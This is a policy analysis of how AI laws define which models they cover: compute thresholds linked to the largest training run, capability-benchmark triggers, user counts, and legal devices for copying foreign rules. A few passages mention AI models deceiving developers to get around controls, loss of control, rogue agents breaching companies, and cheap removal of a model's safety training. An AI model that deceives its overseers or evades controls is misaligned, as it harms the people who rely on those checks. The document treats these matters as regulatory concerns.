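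Lists of uses can also go out of date because they omit uses that only later become common. When the Commission drafted its list of banned uses in 2021, few people could make a convincing fake nude of a classmate. AI tools later made it easy, and Regulation 2026/1744 added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Companies had to comply by December 2026. Raposo, who criticises most of the regulation, calls this a good rule that closes a real gap.

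The Chilean deputies' list of banned uses, copied from the 2021 proposal, has the same gap. But by December 2025, before the EU had adopted its ban, Chile's Congress was considering a separate bill on realistic AI imitations of people's faces, bodies and voices.

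## Compute thresholds that move with the largest training run

A legislature can write a formula into its AI law instead of a number, so that the compute threshold rises whenever a developer trains a larger model. Experts suggested something similar for American supercomputer exports in 2000, but the government kept revising its limits by hand. For AI models, the usual formula is

threshold = largest known training run / k,

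where k is a factor the legislature chooses, often ten. If the largest run so far used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule covers every model above 3 × 10^25. This is a frontier-linked threshold, since the frontier means the most compute-intensive models of the time.

Kumar and Manning describe a moving threshold that a regulator could use. The regulator would record the size of the largest model at the start of a three-month period, then apply extra duties to any model trained in that period that is at least a tenth as large. They also forecast the results of using factors of about 3 and 32 instead of 10.

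Another version ignores individual runs and follows the growth trend:

threshold after t years = starting threshold × g^t,

where g is the yearly growth in the compute of the largest runs. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend because it is more robust than a single run. With g at 4.5, the threshold rises by about 13% a month, whatever any one company does.

The trend version can drift away from the models it is supposed to cover. Suppose the threshold starts at one tenth of the largest run and rises 4.5-fold a year, but real training runs only double each year. The threshold overtakes the largest run after

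ln 10 / ln(4.5 / 2) ≈ 2.8 years,

and from then on it covers no new models at all. Someone therefore has to check the trend now and then, which brings back some of the work the formula was meant to save.

### Four years under each rule

Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP in year 0, and the record quadruples at the start of each following year. One country keeps a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another sets its threshold at one tenth of the largest run, so both start at the same level.

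| Year | Largest run | Fixed threshold | One tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

By year 4 the linked threshold is about 256 times the fixed one. The next table shows what happens to five invented models.

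| Model | Training compute | Released | Fixed threshold | Linked threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^25 | year 0 | covers it throughout | covers it until year 1 |
| B | 10^26, then the record | year 0 | covers it throughout | covers it until year 2 |
| C | 3 × 10^25 | year 2 | covers it | never covers it |
| D | 5 × 10^26 | year 3 | covers it | never covers it |
| E | 2.6 × 10^28, then the record | year 4 | covers it | covers it |

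Model D used five times as much compute as B, the leading model of year 0, but the linked rule does not cover it because the largest training runs have grown since then.

Whether A and B stop being covered depends on how the rule is drafted. Kumar and Manning's version compares a model with the record at the start of the period in which it is trained, and a later record does not clearly end its coverage. A rule that retested every model each quarter would drop A and B. With the record growing four- to fivefold a year, a record-breaking model would then lose coverage after 17 to 20 months, perhaps while millions of people were still using it.

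### A steadier number of models

For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year that use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. This count is steadier than the number of models above a fixed threshold because each tenfold range of training compute contains roughly the same number of models, and a threshold linked to the largest run always covers only the top range.

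The count still varies a lot from year to year. Kumar and Manning find 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. The count rose to 31 in 2024 because the largest model was smaller than the trend predicted and many others came close to it. When one company pulls far ahead, the count falls. A regulator could plan its staffing around 15 models a year, but it would need some spare capacity.

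The number of models a regulator must oversee also depends on whether old models drop out. If they stay, 15 new models a year add up to 60 after four years. If they leave when the threshold passes them, the rule covers only about a dozen at any time, because an average model starts about halfway down the tenfold range between the largest training run and the threshold. It therefore drops out after roughly half of the 17 to 20 months the threshold takes to rise tenfold. The EU's unit of 36 staff could assign three people to each of those dozen models.

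### Formula, scheduled review or standing body

Erben and colleagues compared automatic adjustment with two alternatives. They like that a formula keeps up with technology by itself, but they list three drawbacks: developers cannot be sure where the threshold will be, leading companies might disclose information strategically to move it, and the formula may miss improvements in algorithmic efficiency. They consider the last drawback the most serious.

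Under scheduled review, officials reconsider the threshold once or twice a year after consulting companies and technical experts. They can consider evidence of risk and their own workload, neither of which a simple formula includes. But the threshold has to last until the next review. The largest run roughly doubles in six months, so a regulator that reviews twice a year has to set the threshold at about one fifth of the largest run if it wants the threshold to be one tenth by the next review. Companies can also time their projects around a known review date, and a breakthrough can come just after a review.

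The third design gives the job to an expert body that watches the field continuously and can propose a change at any time. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this design, arguing that permanent staff would understand how compute relates to capability better than a committee that meets occasionally, would notice trends between reviews, and could coordinate with regulators abroad. But the body would need a lot of expertise, and companies might face unexpected changes.

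The twice-yearly reviews in their summary can fit this preference, since the same expert body could carry them out and call an extra one when something important happened.

If a law relies on an expert body to update its threshold, the threshold changes only when that body acts. The European Commission already has a specialist office and a scientific panel, but its threshold still hasn't changed. A formula would have changed it automatically.

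Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that regulators should be able to adjust even a threshold that moves automatically. (Heim also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues.) Combining automatic changes with official discretion seems better than relying on either alone, because the threshold keeps moving when officials are busy or under political pressure, and they can overrule the formula if it produces a silly result.

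### Planning around somebody else's model

A company planning a large training run can look up a fixed threshold, but a threshold linked to the largest run depends partly on what its competitors train in the meantime. Kumar and Manning's three-month periods help a little, but Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run takes two to six months, so the threshold could change partway through.

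This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the record for the largest run can only rise. A company that starts below the threshold stays below it, unless the regulator finds that it overestimated the record. One that starts above may spend money on duties that lapse before it finishes, which is annoying but much better than gaining new duties partway through. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds, and the trend version gives companies an exact schedule.

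Sudden jumps are harder to defend. The Center for Data Innovation identifies Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26. If no run between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3 was larger than Gemini's, a one-tenth threshold would have gone, on Epoch AI's estimates, from

5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25

in a single step. The first figure is stricter than the EU's threshold and the second is more than four times as lenient. Both of Mistral's models on Epoch AI's list lie between the two. One American company's decision to build a very large model would have put France's best-known developer out of reach of the rule, though nothing about Mistral's models had changed.

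Drafters could soften such jumps by basing the threshold on the trend or on the second-largest run. In mid-2025 the second-largest was probably Claude Opus 4, which gives a threshold about a third as high. The law could also let the regulator designate a risky model below the threshold, as the EU's does. Erben and colleagues cite that power as a reason the threshold doesn't have to be perfect. But the regulator has to justify each designation, so if a jump exempts twenty models at once, it could have to justify twenty designations.

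### Figures that nobody checks

Under a fixed threshold, a company's compute figure affects only its own duties, but if the threshold is linked to the largest training run, the figure for that run also affects every other company's duties.

Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run. If the leading company has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and its main rivals have used 2 × 10^26, the threshold should be 10^26, which covers them all. If the leader falsely claims 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and no longer covers the rivals or the leader's smaller models. If the leader keeps its run secret, the largest known run is 2 × 10^26 and the threshold falls to 2 × 10^25, which covers smaller developers the rule was never meant for. Secrecy is probably more likely than exaggeration, since many companies already publish too little for outsiders to calculate their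 compute. Erben and colleagues worry about strategic disclosure under all three designs, but under the other two, officials can at least disregard a figure they don't believe.

Checking is difficult. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. A regulator can make a rough estimate from the hardware:

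compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves. For 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, this gives

10^5 × 10^15 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Chip utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. An inspector who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation could only narrow the run's compute to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 operations. A threshold tied to that run would be equally uncertain.

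Erben and colleagues want companies to report two estimates of training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's parameters and training data. The two normally agree to within a factor of two, so a large gap would be suspicious. They would also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since the company may have used more than it admits. A model that performs unusually badly for its reported compute could be a sign that the company exaggerated to raise the threshold.

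Ansari thinks cloud providers' billing records can already be used for this purpose, but they miss companies that train on their own machines. Meters built into the chips would be more reliable. He cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

### The leaders and the dangerous models

Even with perfect figures, a linked threshold identifies only the models that used the most compute. It does not estimate what a model can do or how much harm it could cause. Kumar and Manning also raise this limitation, since a model's risk may depend on its absolute capabilities rather than its distance from the leader.

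Suppose that model B in the table could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. It can still do that in year 2, when the linked threshold passes it. At the rate of improvement invented earlier for the EU's threshold, another developer could match B in year 2 with

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The linked threshold is then 1.6 × 10^26, about 14 times too high to cover the new model. The fixed one covers it, just.

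Linking the compute threshold to the largest training run is reasonable if the aim is to learn early about new dangers. Heim and Koessler think it is most important to include models beyond the current frontier, because their capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. By the time a capability is two years old, a hospital may have fixed its weaknesses. Erben and colleagues would deal with the spread of older capabilities mainly through other rules and lower the compute threshold only as a last resort.

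That answer works for duties to notify the government, run tests and report the results. It works much less well for a duty to keep dangerous models secure, because a thief can do the same damage with B whether or not a larger model exists. A legislature that wants both kinds of duty probably needs two thresholds, and only the one for notification, testing and reporting should move with the largest training run.

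Linking also works only if companies keep training ever larger models. Erben and colleagues describe a future in which developers keep their old base models and improve them cheaply through later training, though they saw no sign of this when they wrote. If it happened, the largest run would stop growing, and so would the linked threshold, while the models kept improving.

### Laws and bills that come close

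No AI law or bill appears to set its compute threshold as a fraction of the largest training run. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as describing a group of models that changes over time, but the Act has no formula for adjusting its compute threshold as that group changes.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls for "compute-indexed" regulation, in which a threshold of 10^26 would rise so that it always affected only a small number of systems. It does not specify how the threshold would rise.

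The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that followed Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, initially sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires a Commerce Department official to reconsider it at least every two years. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. By then, the old threshold could be based on figures two and a half years old. If the largest training run grew four- to fivefold a year, it would be 30 to 55 times larger after that time.

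The official could only raise the threshold and would have to go back to Congress to lower it. This is odd because, under the bill, the threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower it.

Other governments have expressed the idea in words, as South Korea did with its condition about cutting-edge technology. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Trump administration's voluntary testing framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the term. A phrase like that doesn't go out of date, but a company can't calculate whether it applies. Outsiders also can't read this framework, because the White House isn't publishing it.

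The closest thing to a working formula was in an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish their weights. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful model with published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. If F is the rule's fixed level and P is the compute behind the largest published model, the effective threshold was

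the larger of F and P.

The threshold would therefore have risen automatically as open models advanced, as Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) also noted. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt.

Tying the threshold to the largest open model makes more sense than tying it to the largest model overall, because restricting exports of a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But the rule compared training compute, not quality. If a company had trained an open model inefficiently, the rule could have exempted closed models that used less compute and were more capable.

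The rule was never properly tested. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, no existing model reached its limits in January 2025, and companies had 120 days to comply. The Commerce Department under President Trump then said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, as WilmerHale's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* reported.

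### What a follower would need

The export rule shows how much support such a formula requires. Companies could classify their own models using guidance from the Commerce Department and technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that companies might struggle to compare a closed model with a published one, and that they could ask the Commerce Department to do it. This was the easy case, because anyone could download and study the reference model.

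A regulator in a small country that tied its threshold to the largest training run of any kind would need the compute figure from a company that may have no office there. If the company sells in the country, the regulator could demand the figure as a condition of sale, though the company might prefer to leave a small market. Belfield proposes making access to the newest chips depend on taking part in frontier regulation. This would give a government leverage over developers, but only a few governments control the supply of those chips.

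The regulator could use public estimates instead. Epoch AI's estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2 when it works from test scores. A run that it put at 5 × 10^26 could therefore have used anything from 2.3 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27, and a threshold set at a tenth of that run should be between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26. A company whose training run fell in that range could reasonably complain that the state had imposed duties on it because of a private group's guess.

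For most jurisdictions that copy laws from elsewhere, a threshold that rises on a fixed schedule is therefore more practical. A law could set the threshold at 10^26 operations in January 2027 and double it every six months, which would bring it to 6.4 × 10^27 by January 2030. Companies could calculate whether the threshold applies to them, and the regulator could apply the rule without secret figures. In case growth in training runs slows, the legislature could make the increases stop after two years unless the regulator confirms that the largest models are still growing.

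## Rules triggered by what a model can do

A threshold that rises on a schedule still counts only training compute, so it misses models that gain their abilities in other ways. A capability trigger applies the rule once tests of the model itself show that it has reached a stated level.

### What a training count misses

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways to get more out of a model without a larger training run: using more inference compute on each answer, adding scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent), and compressing a large model's abilities into one small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

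The effect of inference compute is easiest to see when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model finds a working attack on some software in 5% of attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92,

although nobody has trained the model any further. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go might need only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer. This is an illustration and not a measurement, but such a model would be well below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

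Ansari compared the AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none bases a duty on inference compute. California, New York and South Korea also count only training compute. The EU comes closest to counting inference, because the Commission's guidelines include the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

Improvements in efficiency cause a similar problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold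 drop, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

The 13-fold figure measures price, not training compute, so a regulator can't use it to work out how far to lower a compute threshold. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train.

Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens per task. Customers were spending some of the savings from cheaper tokens on more inference compute, which no threshold counts.

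### A score on a combined index

The most detailed design for a capability trigger comes from one of the expert studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, start with a table of many models' scores on several benchmarks. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models. Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so this sum serves as a rough measure of general ability. With 33 models and four benchmarks, the method produced these weights:

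| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH level 5 | hard mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | simple programming | 1.98 |

The formula multiplies each result, written as a fraction (75% is 0.75), by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

The regulator then picks a reference model and uses its score as the trigger. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example. Nine of the 33 models scored at least that high. The weights were almost equal, so a regulator could use something close to a plain average with little loss.

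They call the data a proof of concept, and it has obvious faults. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly scored 73% on the hard mathematics problems, against 48% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth, while the same company's DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. A regulator who saw only the final scores would have exempted R1.

A high score on an index also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index, according to *Our latest work*.

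### Tests for one danger

A trigger can instead use tests for a specific danger, as the US executive order of June 2026 does for cyberattacks. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) explains that the government cannot block the release. The White House finalised the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

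Developers can't easily train their models on secret tests, which makes the results more trustworthy. But if a legal trigger depends on a secret test, governments without access to the test can't copy the trigger into their own laws.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025), who also co-wrote the index study, proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks measure how readily a model does harmful things, such as helping with a cyberattack when asked. The paper argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, and that a very capable model need not be dangerous. On AI Luminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of risk, many models failed more than 10% of the time.

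Under this proposal, every general-purpose model would get cheap capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored high enough on the capability tests, showed warning signs, or were meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis would get the expensive safety tests. The proposal could miss the kind of model Vanschoren worries about, one that is mediocre in general but unusually good at, say, biology.

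Safety benchmarks are fairly mature for cyberattacks, but not for manipulation or loss of control. In one manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money, and the result may not predict much about how well the model would persuade a person.

A good safety result may also stop being valid once someone modifies the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for under $200. If anyone can download a model's weights, a test of its refusals applies only to the version its developer published. For these models, a trigger based on what they can do seems safer than one based on whether they refuse harmful requests.

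### Counting users

The number of people who use a model can matter regardless of how capable the model is. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm with a thousand users but could shift public opinion with fifty million. Another expert study published by the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, considers how to measure a model's reach. It treats such harms as less severe than the possible catastrophes from very capable models, but almost certainly happening already.

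The Commission can consider a model's number of end users when it designates the model, in addition to the AI Act's figure of 10,000 registered business users. The study suggests that companies report each month how many people sent more than a set number of requests to a model they offer. The regulator would add up the figures from every company that hosts the model. Reporting might start at thousands of users, but a model's reach would count as a risk factor only once it had millions of users.

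The count would include some people twice and leave out anyone who runs a model privately at home. According to the study, company reports are still better than public figures such as downloads, which show little about use, and better than surveys, since few people know which version of a model they are using.

Thresholds based on user numbers should stay useful longer than those based on compute, because they measure a model's reach however it was trained. But users can be counted only after release, and the EU's extra duties don't fit the problems of wide use very well. For instance, protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't reduce political bias.

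### A fixed score and a moving one

A capability trigger can be absolute, such as a score of 75% on a test, or relative to the best models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems relatively, as those "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The paper uses this definition to describe which companies need outside audits, but a law could use it too.

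The table shows invented scores on a test with 200 questions. The absolute trigger stays at 75%, and the relative trigger is the best score from a year earlier.

| Year | Best model | Best model for a home computer | Absolute trigger | Relative trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 45% | 75% | 55% |
| 1 | 88% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | 75% | 98% |

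In year 0, the absolute trigger covers only the best model. By year 2 it also covers a model that runs on a home computer, so a hobbyist who publishes an adapted version could end up with duties written for the largest AI companies. The relative trigger does not cover that model until year 4.

By then the test is close to useless for ranking models. At a score of 98%, chance alone produces a standard error of

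√(0.98 × 0.02 / 200) ≈ 0.01,

or one percentage point, which is the whole gap between the home model and the leader. When scores crowd together near the top, a benchmark has saturated. An absolute trigger still works after that, in the sense that anyone can tell whether a model scores above 75%, but it covers nearly everything. A relative trigger stops working because the test can no longer show who is ahead.

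Cheap models may catch up even faster than the table shows. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A law that used Brundage and colleagues' definition might therefore cover some models that people run at home.

Leaked test questions cause the opposite problem, because a model trained on the questions and answers scores higher without being more capable. Zhu found that removing benchmarks with signs of leaks left the ranking of models almost unchanged but altered the gaps between them. Leaks could therefore push a model over an absolute trigger while barely affecting a relative one.

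As with compute, an absolute trigger suits a rule about lasting dangers, while a relative one suits a regulator who wants early warning of new abilities. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. A strict reading of *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act could exclude a model only a few months behind the leaders.

### Results that arrive after training

Nobody can test a model before it exists, and Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run. If a rule requires strong protection against theft only after tests show that a model has a certain capability, someone could steal the model before the tests are finished.

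Some abilities also emerge only after release, as the recital acknowledges. For example, a customer might connect a model to better tools months after the company tested it. The practical answer is to tie the early duties, such as notification and security, to compute, and to repeat the tests after release.

### Tests that wear out

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models were all within one percentage point of the maximum score. They thought HumanEval, one of the four tests in their formula, might already have stopped distinguishing between the best models by May 2025, five months before the study came out.

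Under the formula, there was little room left for higher scores. A perfect model would score 4.90, and one with 99% on every test would score 4.80. That 0.10 gap is about half the gap between GPT-4o and its cheaper version, GPT-4o mini.

They recommend updating the benchmarks, the trigger and the testing instructions every six months. If the regulator moved the trigger by replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference model, the number of models covered would drop from nine to two. A country that copied the formula in October 2025 and brought it into force two years later would have missed four updates. A copied capability trigger can therefore go out of date even faster than a copied compute threshold.

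Another problem is that companies need the test questions to check their own models, but published questions leak into training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator keep some hidden questions of its own, which would help catch both leaks and cheating.

### Companies that prefer a low score

Developers normally want high scores, but a capability trigger gives them a reason to want low ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 on the index, just above the trigger of 0.99. To get below it, the developer would have needed to lose only

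(1.108 − 0.993) / 3.27 ≈ 0.035,

or three and a half percentage points, on GPQA Diamond.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a much better result using the same method, its result would replace the company's. They also expect a company with a low score to lose customers, because customers compare models on the same benchmarks.

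The argument that commercial pressure discourages deliberate failure on tests is persuasive for mathematics and programming, because customers would complain about poor performance. But ordinary customers won't complain if a model is bad at designing nerve agents. Outsiders most need to run the tests for dangerous capabilities, because commercial pressure does least to prevent deliberate failure on them.

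There are too few independent auditors. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of audit organisations among the most urgent challenges, and they want auditors to have access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now even a well-staffed regulator would have to take some of what a company tells it on trust.

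### Compute first, then tests

Most of these authors would keep compute as a first filter. Ansari calls it a useful pre-screen. Toh and Jain would follow it with general benchmarks and then tests for dangerous capabilities, which are the most informative and the most expensive.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also put their benchmarks in stages, with illustrative cut-offs. A model that gets below 65% on MMLU-Pro is out. The rest take GPQA Diamond, with a cut-off of 40%, and MATH level 5, with a cut-off of 45%. Only the survivors take the remaining tests, which in a full version would include long programming tasks. If failing either of the middle tests is enough to exclude a model, their own data give

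33 models → 14 → 11 → 9.

The shortcut would have saved a lot of testing and still ended with the same nine models that pass the full formula. It also would have dropped DeepSeek-R1 at the first step, because testing in stages doesn't correct for a broken test.

The weak point is the compute filter itself. If it is set at 10^25, a small model that relies on heavy inference never reaches the tests, and the rule has the same gap as before. A lower filter would work better. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 in 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person three days. At those limits, giving all 324 the first test would cost

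324 × $1,000 = $324,000

and 972 working days, or about four years of one person's time. Spread over all the developers, that is a small burden. The later tests cost far more per model, but few models would get that far.

### Capability triggers in law

No AI law in force appears to use a specific test score as its trigger. The AI Act comes closest, but the EU has not settled on a test, and the expert studies do not bind the Commission.

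| | What brings a model or company in | Role of capability | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | the formal condition, without an agreed test | yes |
| California and New York | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | developers set their own thresholds | yes |
| US order of June 2026 | results on secret cyber tests | the trigger itself | no |
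| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending for the heavier duties | some incidents must be reported | not yet law |
| Company frameworks | the company's own thresholds | the trigger itself | mostly no |

Illinois has since adopted the 10^26 threshold too, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Federal bills also still use compute thresholds. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one that uses 10^26 and lets the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

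The FRONTIER Act would respond to what models do, but only after they have done it. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an article from the Canary Institute, explains that the bill would give a developer 72 hours to report that it had lost control of a model, or that a model had deceived it to get around its controls. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither provision depends on a benchmark, so neither would stop being useful once models reach the top scores.

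Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have voluntary frameworks with capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as tighter security or measures to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. The company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached one, and it can rewrite the framework later. It can therefore respond quickly to new abilities, but it can also be lenient with itself when it is under commercial pressure.

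State laws have made these frameworks partly enforceable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that only modest state measures that mirrored industry practice became law. California requires large developers to follow their own risk plans. This rule has no capability threshold that could go out of date, but two companies with equally capable models can have quite different duties under it.

Maldonado wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write a capability-based definition and keep it current. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how this could work, with a broad definition in the statute and a more technical one that an agency writes and can update. A government that copied only the statute would have the broad definition without the technical one.

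## Legal devices that tie a copy to its source

A government that copies an AI law can decide in advance what happens when the source changes. Suppose a country wants developers to register any model above the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Its drafters could write the rule in at least four ways. The table gives an invented statutory sentence for each and shows what would happen if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 in January 2028.

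| Device | Sentence in the follower's law | Effect of the EU's change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy | "A developer must register any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations." | none, until the legislature amends the law |
| Dynamic reference | "A developer must register any model trained with more floating-point operations than the number in Article 51(2) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as amended from time to time." | the follower's threshold rises the same day |
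| Ministerial power | "A developer must register any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or another number that the Minister sets by regulation." | none, until the minister acts |
| Expiry date | "Until 1 January 2030, unless Parliament extends this section, a developer must register any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations." | none until 2030, when the whole duty may lapse |

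Under the dynamic reference, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be freed from the duty at once. Under the fixed copy it would have to wait for Parliament to amend the law, and under the ministerial power it would have to wait for the minister to act. If Parliament did nothing, the expiry clause would end the duty in 2030 both for this developer and for the developer of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute.

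A dynamic reference brings in only the text it names. The sentence above would import the EU's number but not the Commission's guidelines on how to count compute. It also passes on only the changes that the source makes. The EU has never changed its threshold, so a country that had adopted the dynamic reference in 2024 would have the same number today as a country that had copied it. By contrast, a dynamic reference to the EU's start date for high-risk systems would have moved the follower's date from August 2026 to December 2027 without any action by its legislature.

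### How EU law reaches Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. In return, they continuously adopt EU laws that affect that market, as the Norwegian government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains. Every EU act and every later amendment needs its own decision, so the arrangement is not a dynamic reference, though it resembles one.

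First, experts in the three countries' ministries and at the secretariat of EFTA, the organisation the three belong to, work out whether an act falls under the agreement and whether it needs adapting. According to Ísland.is, an adaptation might give an EFTA body the role that an EU body plays in the EU. A joint committee of the three countries and the EU then decides to add the act to the agreement. If a country has to change its statutes, its parliament must also consent, and the agreement allows six months for that.

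Liechtenstein's official gazette shows that the later steps can take more than two years. The committee agreed on 8 May 2025 to take over an EU financial regulation from 2023. Liechtenstein's parliament consented on 3 October, and the decision took effect there on 1 May 2026, according to the Government of Liechtenstein's *Kundmachung vom 20. Mai 2025 des Beschlusses Nr. 118/2025 des Gemeinsamen EWR-Ausschusses* (2026). Another decision, number 70/2024, dated 15 March 2024, took effect in Liechtenstein only on 1 August 2026.

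The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted a total backlog of 595 acts on 8 April 2026. These acts already applied in the EU, but the committee had not yet taken them over, and 381 had been in that position for six months or more. The backlog was 561 acts in October 2024 and 615 a year later.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the wait. The committee took over 252 acts between its May and November 2025 reports, and another 388 from late November to mid-May 2026, which makes 640 in about a year. If the queue stays about the same length, the average wait is

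595 / 640 ≈ 0.93 years,

or 11 months. The true figure is probably higher, since the committee takes over some acts before their EU start date and those never join the queue. The estimate also leaves out whatever happens after the committee's decision, such as Liechtenstein's extra year.

Some acts get stuck for much longer. The committee's list of unresolved files includes a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food.

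### The AI Act in the queue

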